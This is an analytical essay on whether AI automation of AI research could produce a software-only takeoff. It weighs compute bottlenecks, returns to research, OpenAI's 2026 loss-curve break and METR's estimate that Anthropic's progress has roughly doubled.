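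*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) provides some evidence on f from interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. They expected AI to take over coding and debugging first. Debugging looked promising partly because a fix is easy to verify, so an unreliable assistant can still help. They thought choosing research directions and analysing results would be hardest to automate. Judging by how some of them described their days, agents that could pass the engineering tests of the time might automate about half of their working hours. By the formula, that alone could at most double the speed of their work. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, but evaluations of open-ended research suggest that the same parts are still the hard ones.

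A fixed share of human work can prevent a takeoff as well as reduce the speed-up. Suppose people have to do 10% of the research and their number doesn't grow. Total effort can then rise at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI the chips can run. Once effort reaches that ceiling, each doubling of efficiency still requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so even at r = 1.5 it takes 59% longer. A takeoff therefore requires f to keep rising towards 1 as well as r to stay above 1.

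The formula assumes that research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, which is too strict. A developer can do more of whichever kind takes fewer resources and less of the other. Autoresearch, for example, runs hundreds of mediocre experiments in place of careful thought about which ones to run. But an agent that works this way can make only the kinds of progress that a score can measure.

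This restriction also lowers r. Suppose r is 1.5 for the field as a whole, but agents can do only the kind of research that produced a third of past gains (on a logarithmic scale). Extra effort then raises efficiency only a third as fast, so the effective r is 0.5 and the loop dies out. For the effective r to exceed 1, agents would need to be able to do the kinds of research that produced more than two thirds of past gains. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, model research accounted for about one third of the gains and data research for the rest. A takeoff could therefore depend on whether agents can improve training data, where loss is a poor guide and small tests may not predict what helps a large model.

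### Chips as the bottleneck

Programs that check experiments also need chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the amount of hardware stays the same, each has a hundredth as many chips for experiments. The extra researchers can think harder about what to try, but they can't test more ideas unless each test needs less computing power.

Whitfill and Wu asked in 2025 how far research labour can replace compute. Their answer depends on whether progress requires experiments near the scale of the largest models. In their results, labour and compute are substitutes if smaller experiments are enough, so a developer with more researchers needs fewer chips per researcher. If progress does require near-full-scale experiments, the two are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips achieves little.

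Some advances work better in larger training runs, which strengthens the objection because estimates of r come from years when training runs kept growing. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design. Suppose it saves only 10% of compute when researchers discover it, but makes training four times as efficient once developers' training runs are a thousand times larger. Anyone who measures progress at the larger size credits the researchers with a fourfold gain. In a software-only takeoff, training runs wouldn't grow a thousandfold, so the gain would stay at 1.1-fold.

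Epoch AI calculates that if the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues hold up to 10²³ FLOP, software efficiency improved by a factor of 2.23 a year. With research inputs growing threefold a year, as before, r would be about 0.7. Refinements that help equally at every scale made up only about 12% of the efficiency gain, measured logarithmically. Counting those alone, r would be about 0.1. Both values of r are probably too low, because they leave out gains from better training data.

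Davidson accepts that scale-dependence counts against a takeoff but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. In another hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Reaching the new model's performance with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would train a model with the new algorithms on 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model's performance with the old algorithms took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5-fold.

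This correction is small compared with the one for mixture-of-experts, but it would still lower an estimated r of 1.3 to just below 1. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is about three quarters of a 3.3-fold gain. Davidson's reply also relies on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

### Getting more from a fixed stock of chips

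Researchers who expect a takeoff have several answers to the compute objection. The simplest is to run most experiments on small models and extrapolate with scaling laws, though this can miss ideas that help only in large runs.

Better researchers could also choose better experiments. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 experiments for each change that helped. An agent whose ideas worked one time in seven would make the same progress with a fifth of the chips. Even an agent that never failed would need one run per improvement, so better choices could cut the number of runs by a factor of about 35 at most. Some changes also need many reruns to show that they helped, and better ideas would reduce the number of reruns only if they had larger effects.

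Large training runs may also come to need less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including those at the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less (quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026, a Chinese report on Anthropic's published loss curve). Anthropic has therefore improved its models a great deal without much larger training runs. However, these figures leave out the experiments that led up to each run, and the objection is about the compute those experiments need.

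Efficiency gains let a developer run more experiments near the frontier if those experiments have to match the best models in ability, but not if they have to match them in compute. Suppose a developer has 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments and needs 10²⁵ for each large test, which allows 100 tests. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, it can train a model as good as the old ones with 10²⁴ FLOP, and run 1,000 tests at that level of ability. But the developer wants to know what will work in its next large model, which will again use as much compute as it can get. If only tests at 10²⁵ FLOP can show that, it can still run only 100.

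Training time also limits the loop, even with perfect checks. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says that outside estimates of how long the largest training runs take are usually three to four months. If every turn of the loop needed a new pretraining run of that length, there would be at most three or four turns a year. In the table above, the tenth doubling at r = 1.5 takes only three weeks, so it would have to come from shorter runs or from changes made after pretraining.

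Post-training is the most obvious way for AI software to improve itself without more hardware. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a developer could complete the early rounds of self-improvement without a new pretraining run. The agents would then have to rely on benchmarks, because validation loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

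### OpenAI's loss since February

Data that companies published in late 2026 might show whether a feedback loop has already begun. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

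The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how large this change is, using a starting loss of 0.90 and the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If text were perfectly predictable, so that the irreducible loss was zero, lowering the loss by 0.022 would take about 1.3 times as much compute, and lowering it by 0.156 would take about eight times as much. With an irreducible loss of 0.5, the larger reduction would take about 200 times as much. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the exponent comes from very small models. Better software and more chips can both contribute to the increase, but the loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

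The size of the break depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, gives METR's range as about four to ten times. Thirteen models are also few data points for estimating two slopes and the date of the break between them.

gw, who writes under a pseudonym, thinks mostly public information explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research all at once, and then used compute that had been waiting for a working recipe. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other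 explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The published losses fit this account quite well. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the newest model in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of nearly 0.06 a year. That is much faster than before the break and much slower than after it, as one would expect if a delay had slowed progress and then ended. Anthropic's loss had fallen steadily before 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat. If AI assistance were the main cause, both companies should show a similar break, since both use coding agents heavily. But the comparison is weak because the two companies measured loss on different data.

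The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. If AI systems are producing the improvements, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster.

METR also looked for the break in measures of ability, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own index changes pace at the same time as the loss. In a research note of 5 December, which had less review than METR's full reports, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible reason. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Gains in using tokens raised the indexes while the loss was flat, and the reverse may have happened in 2026. If that is right, neither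 the loss nor the indexes alone measure how fast OpenAI's research is moving.

### Anthropic at twice its earlier pace

METR had access to internal data at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

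Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, which METR says may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

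METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

nostalgebraist (2024) raises an objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year and now covers METR's findings. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast, and their rise has been roughly linear since. Because each company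 sped up once, by a similar amount, the best available models are not improving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same reinforcement learning effect, arriving a year later.

This explanation needs fewer assumptions than METR's, because nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when agents were much weaker. It also fits METR's finding that the indexes show no new break for OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI uses coding agents as heavily as anyone, so if they were doubling the pace of research, it should have had a second speed-up. The opposing evidence is mostly in data that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about them.

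dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. The data fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. dprkay's guess is that the speed-up has reached about twofold only recently and was nearer 1.5-fold for much of 2026. Hiring may have contributed as well. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Reinforcement learning already seems to take a very high share of training compute, so raising that share can't produce many more gains.

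Benchmarks also overrepresent the work that is easiest to speed up. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration in four metrics and found none in the one built on a benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise covers only well-specified tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes and 41 times as long as those Google observes. Different ways of measuring may explain some of that gap, but it is too large to ignore. The benchmark trend is probably a poor guide to how fast the share f is growing.

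Even METR's central estimate is consistent with very different values of f. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By the speed-up formula, AI could have made 42% of the work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, or made all of it 1.7 times faster. In the first case, better models would add almost nothing until people found a way to automate the remaining 58%. In the second, each better model would speed up all the work a little more.

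Either way, compute and the number of researchers were both growing during the acceleration, even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause. We therefore can't tell from the figures what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson wants companies to publish how much gain a year's new algorithms bring at the previous year's compute, which would come much closer to showing this.
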